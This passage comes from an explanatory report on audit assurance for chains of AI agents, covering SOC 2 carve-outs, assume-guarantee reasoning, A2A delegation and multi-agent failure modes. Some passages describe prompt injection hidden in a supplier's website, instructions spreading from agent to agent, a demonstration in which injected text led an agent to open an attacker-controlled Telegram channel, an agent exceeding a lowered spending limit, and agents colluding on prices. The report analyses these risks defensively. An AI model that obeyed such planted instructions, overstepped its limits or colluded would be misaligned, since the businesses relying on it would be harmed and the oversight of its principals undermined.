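Terry O'Brien of Schellman, an audit firm, told the journal that any five reports from such a source are the same apart from the client's logo. The vendors reply that their tools make SOC 2 cheaper and more accessible. That may benefit customers too, since a small supplier that could never have afforded an examination may now have one. Many of the critics work for firms that lose business to cheaper competitors, so they are not neutral either. They accept that collecting evidence automatically is better than asking clients for dozens of screenshots, and object mainly to the pressure on auditors to finish quickly.

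That pressure can be written into contracts. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* describes terms that can threaten an auditor's independence, such as those that let the vendor set the audit fee, impose a fixed deadline or sit in on the auditor's discussions with the client. Some contracts make the auditor pay the vendor for access to the evidence. An auditor who gets most new clients from one vendor also has a financial reason not to upset it.

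The most serious accusations concern Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software. In *Delve*, an anonymous group called DeepDelver accused the company of giving customers fabricated evidence of board meetings and tests that never took place, and of sending those customers to auditors who signed without checking. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the group examined 494 SOC 2 reports and alleged that 493 were nearly identical, down to the grammatical errors. Delve denies the claims. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports Delve's position that independent auditors are responsible for the opinions and that the supposed fake evidence consisted of standard templates. The group's figures need some caution because the accusers are anonymous and the figures come from a leaked spreadsheet.

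The AICPA has responded through peer review, the system in which accountants inspect one another's firms. In May 2026, it told reviewers that looking at a single SOC 2 file is often not enough, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. If a firm's timetables look unreasonable or there are other warning signs, reviewers may now compare several engagements, often about five. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the reviewer will probably conclude that the work did not follow professional standards. AICPA staff also planned to contact the leaders of these reviews early on, starting in June.

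This guidance suggests how little a customer can detect alone. Peer reviewers can see the auditor's working papers and may still need five files to recognise a template, whereas the manufacturer has one report from A and no working papers. The manufacturer can look up the audit firm's peer review results, ask how long the examination took, and check whether the tests fit an agent that buys pumps or would suit any software company. If these checks raise no concerns but the auditor invented the results, the manufacturer will probably not find out from the report.

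### What the customer of a hosted agent can control

A could reasonably ask the manufacturer to limit the agent's access and spending, because the manufacturer can enforce both limits on systems that it or its bank controls. The manufacturer can give the agent a login that lets it read the parts catalogue and create orders but not change a supplier's bank details. It can also have its bank refuse any payment above a set amount and cap the monthly total, so that the agent cannot get round the limit by splitting an order. The same cap applies to A's agent, B's agent and any agent behind them.

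An employee can also approve orders before they go out. This works fairly well for prices and quantities, which the employee can compare with earlier purchases, but badly for vetting if the screen shows only a supplier's name and the word "passed". To judge the vetting, the employee would have to see who did the check, when, and against which records. An employee who receives two hundred requests a day will probably approve most of them unread, so the manufacturer may get more from reviewing a few large or unusual orders properly.

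The manufacturer can keep only some of the logs itself. It can record the instructions it gave and every order that reached its own systems. But the messages between A's agent and B's, and between B's agent and C's, pass through other companies' computers, so the manufacturer can see them only if those companies keep records and agree to share them.

Restricting partners depends on A even more. The manufacturer can instruct A to use only B, but A's software has to enforce the instruction, and B must not pass the work on. If A offers no such setting, or has no agreement with B about passing work on, the customer cannot perform the CUEC "the customer restricts the agent's partners", though an auditor could still find it adequately described.

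### When the customer does not know which partner took part

Careful reading also depends on knowing the partner's name. A payroll provider that uses one cloud host all year can name the host in its report, and customers have time to ask for the host's own report. B's agent may choose agent C halfway through a purchase and never use it again, so the manufacturer cannot ask C's operator for a report or check the operator's record before the order goes out. If the operator announces a data theft next month, the manufacturer cannot tell whether its own list of likely suppliers was in the stolen data.

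No one can be sure, either, that the controls C expects from its own customers are in place. If C's operator has a SOC report, one of the CUECs in it may be that customers specify which countries' sanctions apply. B is C's customer, so B would have to specify them. But B may not know that the manufacturer sells to Europe as well as America, because A's agent sent only a list of names. Each company could carry out the CUECs it knows about, and still no one would tell C where the manufacturer sells.

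A security engineer might reply that the manufacturer does not need to know about C if it chooses the agent's permissions well. If the bank refuses payments above €20,000, it refuses them no matter who recommended the supplier. An agent that never receives the manufacturer's passwords cannot pass them to a partner. The keys that Cloudflare's customers kept out of their support cases were safe for the same reason. Security engineers call this least privilege, which means giving each program only the access its task requires. Unlike reading reports, it also works against partners whose reports are out of date, badly audited or missing.

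The reply is right about losses that grow with the money or access an agent has, but it is weaker for mistakes that fit within the limits. A €900 order to a company under sanctions is well below any sensible cap and may still be illegal. Vetting also requires the agent to send out some information, and the manufacturer can't use permissions to get the supplier list back once C has it. The manufacturer could tighten the limits until such mistakes became impossible, but then the agent could only collect quotes, and people would have to do the buying.

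For some of these mistakes, the manufacturer can check the result instead of checking the partner. Before paying, it can search for the chosen supplier on the official sanctions lists, and a match would expose C's error even if the manufacturer didn't know C was involved. This takes little effort because the lists are public and there is only one name to look up. However, the search would not reveal that a sanctioned person owns the supplier through two other companies.

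## When do opinions on the parts support a claim about the whole?

Suppose the manufacturer has an assurance report with a clean opinion on every company in its purchasing chain (provider A, partner B, lab M and cloud host H). It wants to conclude that no order will go to a company under sanctions. None of the four auditors has stated that conclusion, and whether it follows from their reports depends on how the reports' claims combine. Computer scientists have worked on much the same problem for programs since at least 1981.

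### A carve-out opinion as a conditional

A's report carves out B. S stands for the controls that A assumes B performs (the CSOCs), U for the controls that A assumes the manufacturer performs (the CUECs), and G for the objective that no order goes to a company under sanctions. The auditor's opinion amounts to a conditional claim that, given A's own controls, there is reasonable assurance that G is met if B performs S and the manufacturer performs U.

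A conditional opinion can be correct even when its conditions fail. If B didn't open its sanctions lists all year, A's auditor's opinion would still be correct, because the auditor never said that B did, but the manufacturer couldn't conclude anything about G from it. Computer scientists treat programs the same way. In *A Logical View of Composition*, a system has no obligations when its environment operates incorrectly. The manufacturer therefore needs separate grounds for believing S and U.

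An assumption can also be so demanding that nobody could meet it. If A assumed that B's lists were never even a second out of date, A could hardly be caught breaking its promise, so the promise would be worthless. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) rules out the extreme case by calling a contract "compatible" only if some environment could satisfy its assumptions.

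### How one guarantee discharges another's assumption

Misra and Chandy (1981), in *Proofs of Networks of Processes*, studied programs that run at the same time and exchange messages. They described each program with two assertions, one stating what it may assume about its surroundings and the other what it guarantees in return. This method is now called *assume-guarantee reasoning*.

If A guarantees G on the assumption that B does S, and B guarantees S unconditionally, then A and B together guarantee G with no assumption left about B. B's guarantee has *discharged* A's assumption. Usually B's guarantee has its own conditions, such as that A sends each supplier's full registered name. One of A's guarantees must then discharge that condition.

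Abadi and Lamport (1993), in *Composing Specifications*, posed the general problem. Each part guarantees some property as long as its own assumption holds. When does the whole system guarantee a property M, as long as the outside world satisfies an assumption E? Their answer in *Conjoining Specifications* (1995) requires two main proofs, leaving some technicalities aside:

- E and the parts' guarantees, taken together, imply every part's assumption.
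- E and the parts' guarantees, taken together, imply M.

In the purchasing case, E is the manufacturer's share of the work (U) and M is the objective G. An auditor who matches CSOCs to a supplier's report informally carries out the first proof. The second proof is easier to forget, because reports can match perfectly and still not establish the property the customer wants.

Engineers later used the method for supply chains. Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues wrote *Contracts for System Design* (2018) with car and aircraft manufacturers in mind. These companies assemble subsystems from suppliers that use different design methods. Each subsystem gets a written "contract" that states what it assumes and what it guarantees, so that one named party is responsible for each requirement. A list of CSOCs serves a similar purpose, though in less precise language.

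Researchers now write such contracts for AI agents. Xiao and colleagues describe an agent that must keep refunds within an authorised limit, assuming that a policy service supplies valid authorisations. Their software reports a failed assumption separately from a broken guarantee, so an investigator can tell whether to look at the service or the agent. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) stack three safety layers around one agent, and each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. They call the extension to several agents the most important unfinished work in the field.

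An audit opinion is much weaker than a mathematical proof because it rests on samples and judgement. But a gap that would invalidate the argument from the parts to the whole if every report were certain also invalidates it when the reports are only persuasive.

### Conditions for joining reports

Applied to assurance reports, this reasoning gives five conditions:

- The reader knows every supplier on which the overall claim depends.
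- Each assumption matches something an auditor tested, in both content and period.
- The description of the interface covers every relevant way in which the parties affect one another.
- Any circular assumptions have support from outside the circle or are of a kind that is safe in a circle.
- The separate guarantees together imply the overall claim.

The first condition fails if the manufacturer never learns that agent C did a check for B, although B's own report could fill the gap if B's auditor had tested how B verifies C's answers. (Chains that choose their members at run time make this condition especially hard to meet.)

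Matching takes more care than checking that a report exists. Suppose A's report covers January to December and B's covers January to September:

| What A assumes about B | What B's auditor tested | Is the assumption discharged? |
|---|---|---|
| B updates its sanctions lists daily | Daily updates | Until September |
| B checks names against American and European lists | Checks against American lists | In part |
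| B does not pass checks to other companies | Nothing | No |

A type 1 report from B would not establish any of these assumptions. Even a clean type 2 opinion may not be enough if A assumes that B checks every name, because B's auditor can accept a few failures.

Auditors already follow this kind of dependency inside one company. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text of ISAE 3402 gives the example of a manager who reviews a list of sales above customers' credit limits. The review depends on the list being accurate, so the auditor has to consider whether to test the controls that keep it accurate. When A's compliance officer reviews B's verdicts, the equivalent controls may be at B, where A's auditor has no access under a carve-out.

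*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) sets out conditions for one agent to hand work to another. Two of them go beyond the ordinary matching of the first agent's output to the second's requirements. The first agent's rules must not allow anything that the second agent's rules prohibit, and the first agent's output must still meet the second's requirements after it has corrected an error. For example, if A's agent withdraws a misspelt company name and resends the corrected name without the registration number, B's agent may check the wrong company.

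### Influences outside the interface

Misra and Chandy's programs affected one another only through messages. A's and B's agents may also be connected in ways that don't appear in the messages between them. They might both run on H's computers, use M's model, and read the same web page written by a dishonest pump maker.

Benveniste and colleagues list missing information about interference through shared resources among the recurring causes of failure between manufacturers and suppliers. They also reprint a 2008 industry survey in which 63% of carmakers' integration and testing tasks ran late, a higher share than at any other stage of design. The survey is old and does not isolate shared resources as the cause, but it fits the idea that problems often appear when finished parts are combined.

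When a check uses the same model as the work it checks, one fault can make both fail. If M releases an update that makes its model rely on flattering web pages, B's agent may pass a bad supplier, and A's agent may confirm the verdict for the same reason. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008) avoids this problem by defining combination only for contracts whose uncertain inputs do not overlap. An auditor cannot assume that A and B meet this condition, but can ask them which models, hosts and data sources they use.

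The interface description also has to be simple enough for someone to check. *You Assume, We Guarantee* (Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani) reports that success on large verification problems depended critically on choosing suitable abstractions, or simplified descriptions of the components. A verdict of "passed" is probably too simple a description of B's work, but A can compare "passed against these lists on this date" with its own needs.

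### Assumptions that run in a circle

Suppose A promises to send only genuine company names as long as B approves only genuine ones, and B promises to approve only genuine names as long as A sends only genuine ones. On Monday, A's agent sends a fake name, and on Tuesday, B's agent approves it. If both promises are plain if-then statements, neither company has broken its promise, because the other didn't meet the condition.

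Abadi and Lamport closed this loophole by requiring each guarantee to last at least one step longer than the assumption behind it. Under this rule, A broke its promise on Monday, when B had done nothing wrong. Promises of this kind can then safely support one another, because the first party to fail cannot blame an earlier failure by another.

The argument works only for promises that somebody can break at a definite moment, which computer scientists call *safety properties*. Abadi and Lamport show why with two programs that repeatedly copy each other's number, starting from 0. Suppose the promise for each program is that its number will stay at 0 if the other's does. Both numbers then stay at 0. Now suppose the promise is that each number will eventually reach 1 if the other does. Neither program breaks this promise, but both numbers still stay at 0 forever.

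The same thing could happen in the purchasing chain. A's agent might wait for B's approval before releasing the pump's specification, while B's agent waits for the specification before giving its approval. The pump would then never arrive, even though neither agent had done anything forbidden. A deadline helps because "B answers within an hour of each request" is a promise that B can break at a definite moment. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise lets each agent rely on all the others' obligations, but limits those obligations to safety properties.

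### How doubts accumulate

So far each assumption has been either true or false, but audit evidence leaves some doubt about every one. In an invented example, A's controls have a 0.95 probability of working on any given order, as does each of four assumed controls (two at B, one at H and one at the manufacturer). All five must work to meet the objective.

If five controls each work with probability 0.95 and their failures are independent, the probability that all five work is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. If nobody knows how the failures are related, the probability could be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.95. In 100 typical orders, each control fails on five. At worst, the controls fail on different orders and spoil 25 of them. At best, they all fail on the same five.

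Bhardwaj and colleagues give the general form of these limits, a classical result named after Fréchet and Hoeffding. For n controls that work with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the probability that all of them work lies between

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) and min(p₁, …, pₙ).

| Controls needed | If independent | Guaranteed minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Four at 0.95 and one at 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
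| Four at 0.95 and one unknown | Unknown | 0 | 0.95 |
| Eleven at 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Twenty at 0.95 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.95 |

The row with eleven controls represents A's own controls plus ten CSOCs, roughly the average number that CBIZ counted in a report.

When nothing is known about one control, it might fail on all 100 orders, so the guaranteed minimum is zero however good the other four are. This limits what the manufacturer can prove, but B may still be excellent. A carve-out also rarely leaves the reader with no information about B, because A's monitoring of B gives some evidence.

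When every control has to work, overlapping failures spoil fewer orders than independent ones, so the figure of 0.77 is too low. But overlap is harmful when one control backs up another. If A pays two agents to vet each supplier and each misses 5% of the bad ones, independent misses would let through 0.25% of them, while identical misses would let through 5%. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that agents built on the same model tended to fail together. Separate reports cannot show whether failures overlap, because A's auditor and B's auditor draw their own samples. Somebody would have to test both companies' controls on the same orders.

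Auditing standards attach no such percentage to reasonable assurance, so the manufacturer could not do this sum with real reports. The example also simplifies the auditor's work, because under ISAE 3402 an auditor who finds one control activity ineffective may still conclude that others achieve the same objective. But if no other control makes up for the unexamined fifth one, the guaranteed minimum stays at zero even if the four known controls are perfect, so the manufacturer would do better to learn something about the fifth than to improve the other four.

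### Two limits that do not make one

The manufacturer also hires provider D, whose agent maintains the factory's machines and reorders parts. A's agent and D's agent each have a limit of €10,000 per order. When a pump fails, D's agent detects the loss of pressure and orders a replacement for €10,000. The foreman also emails A's agent to ask for a new pump, and it orders one for €10,000. Both agents have stayed within their limits, but the manufacturer has spent €20,000 on two pumps when it needed one.

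Even if the auditors of A and D had tested the limits perfectly, their work would not show that the two agents together spend at most €10,000 on the pump, which is what the manufacturer wanted. If each agent places one order of at most €10,000, together they could spend up to €20,000. An inclusive report on both companies would not help if it contained the same two objectives, because better evidence that they were met would still not show that the total stays within €10,000.

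For spending, the problem is largely that the manufacturer chose the wrong control. It can instead open a single budget of €10,000 for the broken pump and make both agents draw on it. D's order then uses up the budget, and the system refuses A's. The claim about the total now follows from one control, however the two agents behave.

If both agents read "€10,000 left" in the budget before either one pays, both orders may go through. Abadi and Lamport describe a similar fault in a program that copies a number and then acts on the copy, which is correct only if the original has not changed before the program acts. The budget system therefore has to check the balance and reserve the money in a single step. It also has to treat "replacement pump" and "spare part for line 2" as the same need. Neither agent must have another way to pay, such as a stored company card.

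The budget has to be enforced at a point that every order passes through, such as the manufacturer's ordering system. Xiao and colleagues' software can keep running totals, but only within one session, so a counter in A's system would normally miss D's order. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a stricter checkpoint. An agent has to attach a mathematical proof to each action that the action complies with the contract, and the checkpoint blocks any action whose proof is wrong. The guarantees hold for every agent, under assumptions that do not concern the agent itself. For this claim, the manufacturer would then need evidence about the checkpoint and those assumptions, but not an opinion on either agent.

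Other overall properties are harder to enforce at a checkpoint. A's agent might send B a list of likely pump suppliers while D's agent tells a parts dealer when the old pump failed. Either disclosure could be harmless alone, but a supplier who learned both would know that the manufacturer was desperate and could charge more. A shared control can cap spending by adding up the amounts, but to prevent this leak it would have to work out what outsiders could infer from the two messages together.

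### Examining the whole chain instead

Lamport's *Composition*, subtitled "A Way to Make Proofs Harder", argues against much of the effort that goes into reasoning about components separately. An auditor could instead test the purchasing chain as a whole by sending 300 test purchases through A, B, M and H. If all 300 came out right, and the tests were independent and representative of real orders, the auditor could be 95% confident that the chain succeeds at least 99% of the time, without knowing how the parts' failures overlap.

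Such a result does not stay valid for long if the parts keep changing. Bhardwaj and colleagues limit their reliability certificates to the model versions, arrangement of agents and mix of tasks in their data. If B changes models, the auditor has to test the whole chain again. With separate reports, B's auditor may need to retest only B's part, as long as B still gives the same guarantee under the same assumptions.

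Testing the whole also requires someone with access to all of it. Abadi and Lamport observed that people who specify a reusable component without knowing exactly where others will use it have to make its assumptions explicit. B is in this position because it sells vetting to many buyers and cannot test jointly with each of them.

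## Do the conventions fit agents that call partner agents?

How well the conventions fit depends mostly on whether the companies in a chain settle their partners by contract or let software pick them. A payroll provider can often meet the conditions for joining reports by naming its cloud host, obtaining the host's report and checking that the dates overlap. A partner agent can break those conditions within hours by passing work to a company that nobody had chosen in advance.

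### How one agent calls another

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, is an open standard for calls between agents that different companies have built. Under version 1.0 of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a call from provider A's purchasing agent to partner B's vetting agent would go like this:

1. B publishes an *Agent Card*, a short file that lists the agent's identity, skills and address and explains how callers must identify themselves. A's agent reads the card. If B keeps a fuller card for known callers, A's agent logs in to fetch it.
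2. A's agent sends a message, which can contain ordinary text, files and structured data. It might ask whether the manufacturer may buy from a certain pump maker and attach the company's registration number.
3. B's agent either answers straight away or opens a *task* and returns an identifier for it.
4. While the task runs, A's agent can ask for its status, keep a connection open for updates or arrange for B's agent to notify it. B's agent can pause the task to ask for more information or for authorisation.
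5. The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The result arrives as an *artifact*, for example a one-page vetting report.

A's agent therefore sees a card, some messages, a status and a result. According to a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, it does not see B's tools, memory, model or internal plan. It also does not see the instructions B has written for its own agent. A's agent can ask for the task's history, but B's software may return fewer messages than A requested. If B's agent hands the check to agent C, it does so in a separate call between B and C, and A may see only the task's status change from "working" to "completed".

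Business applications on the web already hide their internals from users, and Google's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* treats a remote agent much like any other such application. Hidden internals are a good reason to want an assurance report on B, but they would not by themselves make either the carve-out or the inclusive method unsuitable.

### Which companies share rules

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026) helps to identify the difficult calls. It sorts deployments by the minimum set of rules that any two interacting agents share. Reid and colleagues wrote the framework at the Gradient Institute for the Australian industry department.

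Under *singular governance*, one organisation controls every agent. Under *federated governance*, several organisations accept common rules, either by agreement or as the terms of a platform. In an *open environment*, no authority binds both sides, and a careful company treats the other agent as possibly hostile. One purchase could involve all three:

| Call | Shared rules | Level |
|---|---|---|
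| A's purchasing agent calls A's invoicing agent | A's own | Singular |
| A's agent calls B's agent | The contract between A and B | Federated |
| B's agent calls C's agent, found in a public directory | None that binds both companies | Open |

Reid and colleagues mainly argue that, with each level, the company that deploys the agent can apply a smaller share of the controls on its own. A can restrict its own agent's tools without asking anyone. It needs B's agreement to test the two agents together. With C, it would have to depend on public infrastructure such as identity registries, most of which is still immature.

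The carve-out method works most naturally at the federated level, where A can write its CSOCs for B into their contract. Neither A nor B can do that with C if they have no contract with C's operator.

The framework mainly classifies possible failures and controls. It is useful here because it shows who could act on each one, but it gives no overall failure rate for commercial agent chains.

### Partners chosen at run time

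*AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, describes two ways an agent can find others. The agent can use a fixed file or address before the task begins, or query a directory during the task as needed. The A2A Project has described directories for a single company and public marketplaces of agents, but A2A sets no standard way to search them. AGNTCY (2026), an open-source project for connecting agents, describes a directory service that others could build on.

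Suppose B's agent has no records for Malta. It searches a public directory, finds three cards that mention Maltese company checks, and picks C's. C's operator wrote the description on the card, so B's agent has based its choice on something close to an advertisement.

B's managers could still technically comply with the carve-out rules by writing that other agents check companies in countries where B lacks records. They could also list daily updates to those agents' sanctions lists as a CSOC. But nobody would have told C's operator about that control. The inclusive method would be impossible, because B's auditor would have to arrange access to a company that B's agent had not yet picked.

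An auditor might miss these calls. If B's agent passes 1% of its checks to a partner agent, an auditor who draws 25 checks at random has a 78% chance (0.99²⁵) of drawing none that were passed on. The auditor can avoid this by asking for a list of every check that B's agent passed on, if B's software keeps one.

### Reports that age quickly

Suppose B's report covers the year to 31 December, the manufacturer reads it the following 30 September, and B changes its agent's model every six weeks. B has then changed the model about six times since the report period ended. If B also revises the agent's instructions every week, it has revised them about 39 times. The name on the card and the contract are the same, but the agent may respond quite differently from the one the auditor examined.

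The tests may provide little evidence even for the year the report covers. B would have used about nine models in that time. If the auditor examined 40 vetting decisions spread evenly over the year, only four or five would come from each model. A model that gets one decision in ten wrong still has a 59% chance of getting all of five decisions right.

Cloud companies also change their software constantly, and their auditors test how the company manages changes rather than testing every version. B's auditor could do the same by checking that B ran 500 standard vetting cases before each new model went live and that somebody stopped any release that did badly. That would make frequent changes easier to audit, but a new model can alter an agent's response to every request, including kinds that the 500 cases leave out. A change to the holiday-pay rules in payroll software, by comparison, normally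 leaves the tax calculation alone.

A may not notice the change. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* requires a version number for the agent, but this number does not identify the model behind it. Some agents can run on more than one model. Staufer and colleagues found that nine of the 30 agents in their index let users choose among model providers, and that HubSpot's agents select a model automatically. B could therefore use different models for two customers on the same day.

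The interface also changes. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, A2A's developers moved the Agent Card and renamed the methods and task states between the 2025 versions and version 1.0. A mismatch between versions usually causes a visible error, so it is less worrying than a change in how the agent judges suppliers.

A bridge letter would not help much with any of this. After six new models, B's managers could hardly state that nothing material had changed unless they had tested each one and could explain why the differences did not matter.

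### Messages that carry instructions

Payroll software treats a number in the "hours" column only as data, but a language model receives data and instructions as the same kind of text and may follow instructions hidden in the data. If a dishonest pump maker hides a sentence on its website telling buyers' agents to skip further checks, B's agent may copy the sentence into its vetting report, and A's agent may act on it. An auditor who described the interface between A and B as "requests and verdicts" would leave out this way for B's agent to affect A's.

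Reid and colleagues call the spread of such instructions from agent to agent *cascading infection*. They cite a risk assessment of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions. Many of these were duplicates from one source, and anyone's agent could read the platform. Attacks on a paid vetting service may be much rarer, though a successful one could be worth more to the attacker.

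Planted instructions can also add a connection that nobody has described. Reid and colleagues recount a demonstration by the security company Zenity Labs in which such instructions led an agent to set up a new chat channel. The agent then accepted Telegram messages from a bot the attacker controlled. Even if an auditor had reviewed every approved connection, the list could have been incomplete within hours.

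A and B can reduce the risk by exchanging forms with fixed fields instead of free text, but forms do less to prevent disagreements about meaning. Reid and colleagues point out that two companies may interpret a field such as "deadline" or "authorised" differently. In the purchasing case, B might use "passed" to mean that no name matched a sanctions list, while A's agent treats it as approval to buy.

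Under a carve-out, A's auditor can still examine part of this risk. Without B's help, the auditor can send A's software suspicious replies and test how it handles them. This test doesn't measure how often B's agent passes such instructions on.

### Authority passed along the chain

A payroll supplier's contract sets out what the supplier may do, and the customer can produce the signed copy. Agents, however, may have to grant permissions in the middle of a job. For example, the manufacturer lets A's agent share a list of likely pump suppliers. A's agent may then let B's agent search a paid company register in A's name, and B's agent may want to give C the same access.

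Under A2A, B's agent can pause its task and ask for authorisation, and the request can pass up the chain until it reaches someone who can decide. But AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that the specification doesn't define what the permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. AGNTCY has an interest in drawing attention to this gap because it promotes technology to fill it, but the documentation in *Enterprise Implementation of A2A* fits its account. If an agent needs extra credentials, the caller has to obtain them outside the protocol, and each agent's operator sets its own rules for authorising requests.

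Two clean reports could therefore leave a gap. A's auditor might find that A grants access only for tasks that customers have requested, and B's auditor might find that B accepts requests only from callers it can identify. Neither finding would show that B's agent stopped using the company register after the check for which A had granted access. Logs may not show this later either, because, as O'Reilly observes, they can show that one service called another without showing that anyone authorised the delegation.

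Reid and colleagues give an example of how timing can cause the same trouble. A company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit during several days of negotiation after realising it meant $10,000. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. An auditor who tested how quickly staff updated spending limits would have found nothing wrong.

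Companies already find access hard to control. In an EY survey of more than 2,000 SOC reports, system access problems made up 52% of the deviations in SOC 1 reports and 40% of those in SOC 2 reports. Auditors test access heavily, which probably raises its share. EY also describes employees who change roles and keep their old permissions. Agents that collect permissions task by task could develop the same problem much faster.

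### Calls that loop back

Suppose A also sells supplier ratings, which its software calculates from past purchases. B's agent asks C about a pump maker, and C's agent looks up A's rating. The rating is high because A's agent bought from the pump maker last year, after B had approved it. B's agent approves the pump maker again, partly because of its own earlier approval. A, B and C may all have clean reports and accurate records, even though nobody has checked a sanctions list since last year.

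Ordinary suppliers may also buy from one another. A cloud host may use a payroll provider that rents servers from it, but the host's payslips do not affect anyone else's pay. In the agent chain, an earlier answer is used as evidence for the next one. The assumptions are then circular, and the reports cannot support the claim about sanctions unless some company in the loop consults an outside source.

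A may not recognise the loop. Under A2A, the agent that opens a task creates the task's identifier, so C's request can reach A as a new task with no obvious connection to the original purchase. The specification recommends that callers refer to related tasks but does not require it. A loop can also form without a chain of live calls. Reid and colleagues describe agents that affect one another through shared records, so B's old verdicts could reach C through a public database months later.

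### What agent developers disclose about testing

Running all the companies' agents together could reveal problems like this, but Reid and colleagues describe a *joint evaluation gap*, in which no participant can examine the combined system because each can access only its own part. A could build an imitation of B's agent to test against, but the results would depend on how closely it resembled the real one.

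A might instead look for tests that B or an outside evaluator had already done. Public documents would probably not help much. Staufer and colleagues found that developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents in the index, and found no information about third-party testing for 23. For business agents, 66% of the safety entries had no public information, compared with 44% for chat agents.

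Compliance documents were easier to find. The researchers found at least one compliance standard, such as SOC 2, for 25 of the 30 agents. HubSpot, for example, listed SOC 2 and named a firm that had done a penetration test, but did not publish the test's methods or results. A company in A's position would therefore be more likely to get evidence about a partner's security than about how the partner's agent makes decisions.

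These figures may not describe partners like B well. The index leaves out agents built for a single field, such as supplier vetting, and paying customers who sign a confidentiality agreement can often see more than the public. Such an agreement would help A learn more about B, but C may be gone before anyone has signed one.

### Hosts and model developers

Cloud host H raises few of these difficulties. A selects H in advance, and H performs operations that A's software specifies. H does not decide which pump supplier to vet or which agent to call next. A can carve out H and rely on H's SOC report much as a payroll provider would.

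Lab M is a harder case, mainly because a change to its model can affect every step that A's agent takes. But A knows who M is and has a contract with it. Reid and colleagues treat a company and the vendor that runs its model as jointly deploying one agent. That makes sense for testing, because when A sends trial purchases through its own agent, the results also cover M's model for as long as the model and A's instructions stay the same. A still needs separate evidence on matters such as who at M can read the manufacturer's data, which a carve-out supported by M's SOC report could provide.

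Outsiders have also studied the large model developers more closely than they have most agent providers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators, and none scored above C+, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. Seven experts based the grades on public material and the companies' survey answers, without auditing the companies' systems. A could learn something from the grades about how seriously M takes safety, but very little about how M's model chooses pumps. A proper examination of M could serve many customers, since so many agents rely on the same few models.

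### Partners on a fixed list

Most of the trouble so far comes from agents that choose their partners freely, and few businesses seem to let their agents do that. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they found that hardly any had set out to make agents coordinate with each other. The agents that dealt with outsiders mostly had narrow jobs and strict limits. When Pactum's agents negotiate with suppliers for Walmart, people still negotiate for the suppliers.

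Adoption of A2A suggests the same. Staufer and colleagues found that six of their 30 agents supported it, all on business platforms, while 20 supported the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. Lumar's *A2A agent card* reports that Microsoft, AWS and Google offer A2A on their agent platforms, but it could not confirm that any organisation publishes a card on the open web, and such a search would not find private cards. Another draft submitted to the IETF proposes that agents in large enterprises form temporary groups for each task, but those agents may all belong to one company.

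The simplest way to connect to a known partner is to enter its details directly in the software's settings, which *Agent Discovery in A2A* describes as straightforward for static relationships. A's agent would then call only B. Their contract could forbid B from passing work on, require notice before a change of model and limit each permission to one check. A could name B in its report, list the CSOCs and review B's SOC 2 report every year.

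B would then look much like the claims-processing firms for which accountants developed these reports. Those firms' employees also used judgement, changed jobs and sometimes misread letters. Auditors examined how the firm trained its clerks and whether a supervisor checked their work, rather than trying to predict what each clerk would do. The old categories fit fairly well for a contracted partner with a stable agent and good records. The comparison is weaker when B changes models, because a new model can repeat the same mistake in all its work, whereas a new clerk's misunderstanding affects only the claims that clerk handles.

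The list also has to be fixed at every link, so B's agent must not be free to pick C. Reid and colleagues add that a company can misjudge its own position when a customer or supplier starts using an agent without saying so. For example, if the pump maker put an agent behind its sales address, A's agent would be negotiating with an agent that no report in the chain mentions, because the pump maker is the seller and nobody had thought of it as a supplier to A's service.

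## Do agents that pass tests alone behave well together?

Agents that pass tests alone do not reliably behave well together. In recent experiments, teams of agents have often done worse than one agent running on the same model, though some have done better. The result depends on the model, the task and how the researchers organised the team. Even when a company has a fixed list of partners, provider A may have tested its purchasing agent and partner B its vetting agent without either company testing them together on the same order. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that safety need not carry over from agents to the system they form, but experiments are needed to find out how often it does.

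### How groups of agents fail

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate:

- *Miscoordination*: agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, as when A's and D's agents each ordered a replacement for the same pump.
- *Conflict*: agents with different goals fail to cooperate. A's agent and a pump maker's sales agent might both hold out for a better price until the factory has to stop.
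- *Collusion*: agents cooperate where they should compete. The sales agents of two pump makers might settle on the same high price.

They also describe seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. Agents may hold different information, or lack a reliable way to make promises and earn trust. A small change to one agent or connection may alter the behaviour of a whole network, and agents that keep adapting to one another may set off feedback loops. Training and competition may favour harmful behaviour. A group may develop abilities or goals that none of its members has. It also gives attackers new openings.

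In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined 1,642 records of work by teams of agents, with failure rates between 41% and 86.7%. They found 14 kinds of failure in three groups: those caused by the system's design, by agents misunderstanding or ignoring one another, and by missing or poor checks on the result.

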